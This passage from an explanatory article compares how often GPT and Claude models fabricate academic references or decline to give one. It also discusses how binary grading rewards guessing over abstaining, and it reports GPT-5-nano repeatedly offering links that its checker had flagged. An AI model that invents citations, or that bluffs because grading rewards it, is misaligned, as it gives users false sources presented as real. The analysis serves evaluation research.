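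GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 all had hallucination rates between 35% and 39%, and most of the later improvement came with GPT-5.5. The researchers note that newer models may do better partly because their training data is more recent.

When asked for one missing reference, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, fabricated about 21 percentage points less often than Claude 3 Haiku. It declined 15 points more often and named a real paper 6 points more often, so abstention accounts for more than two thirds of the difference. Yet Haiku 4.5 still fabricated references when asked for lists, and it had the highest fabrication rate of the ten models in Naser's test.

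Claude Opus 4.8 abstained far more than Opus 4.6, but not very selectively. Its fabricated references fell by 8.3 percentage points and its references to real papers by 43.4, so it lost about five real references for each fabricated one it avoided. Of the references it still gave, 21.3% were fabricated, compared with 18.6% for Opus 4.6, a difference small enough to be chance. That share should have fallen if the model had abstained mainly when it would otherwise have invented a reference. The two models may also differ in what they remember, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstaining.

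Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a real paper earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an invented paper loses points. Opus 4.8 then beats Opus 4.6 only if the loss is more than about 5.2 points, which corresponds to a confidence target of 84%. An author preparing a bibliography might well want a target that high. Under binary grading, however, Opus 4.8 would score 38% and Opus 4.6 would score 81%, so a developer relying on that test would think the newer model was much worse. Kalai and colleagues describe this conflict, but they did not test this task.

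GPT-5.5 also behaves as their argument predicts. When it did not come up with a real paper, it invented one about 70 times as often as it declined. Such cases are rarer because it knows more than earlier models, but it responds to them in the same way. The prompt asked for a complete reference, which may have discouraged it from declining, but users often ask for citations in much the same way.

Search should reduce these cases further, and it probably explains some of the improvement that users have noticed. It is hard to say how much, because the best evidence on search concerns links and bibliographic details, while the best evidence on invented papers comes from models without search. Measuring the effect would require giving the same model the same narrow requests with search on and off, and counting how often it gives a real reference, invents one or declines to give one.

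Even a model with a search tool sometimes needs to abstain. When Rao and colleagues gave their link checker to GPT-5-nano, a small model, it ran the checks but kept proposing links that the tool had just flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, its answers still contained 48 hallucinated links, though it could have dropped them and given fewer sources.
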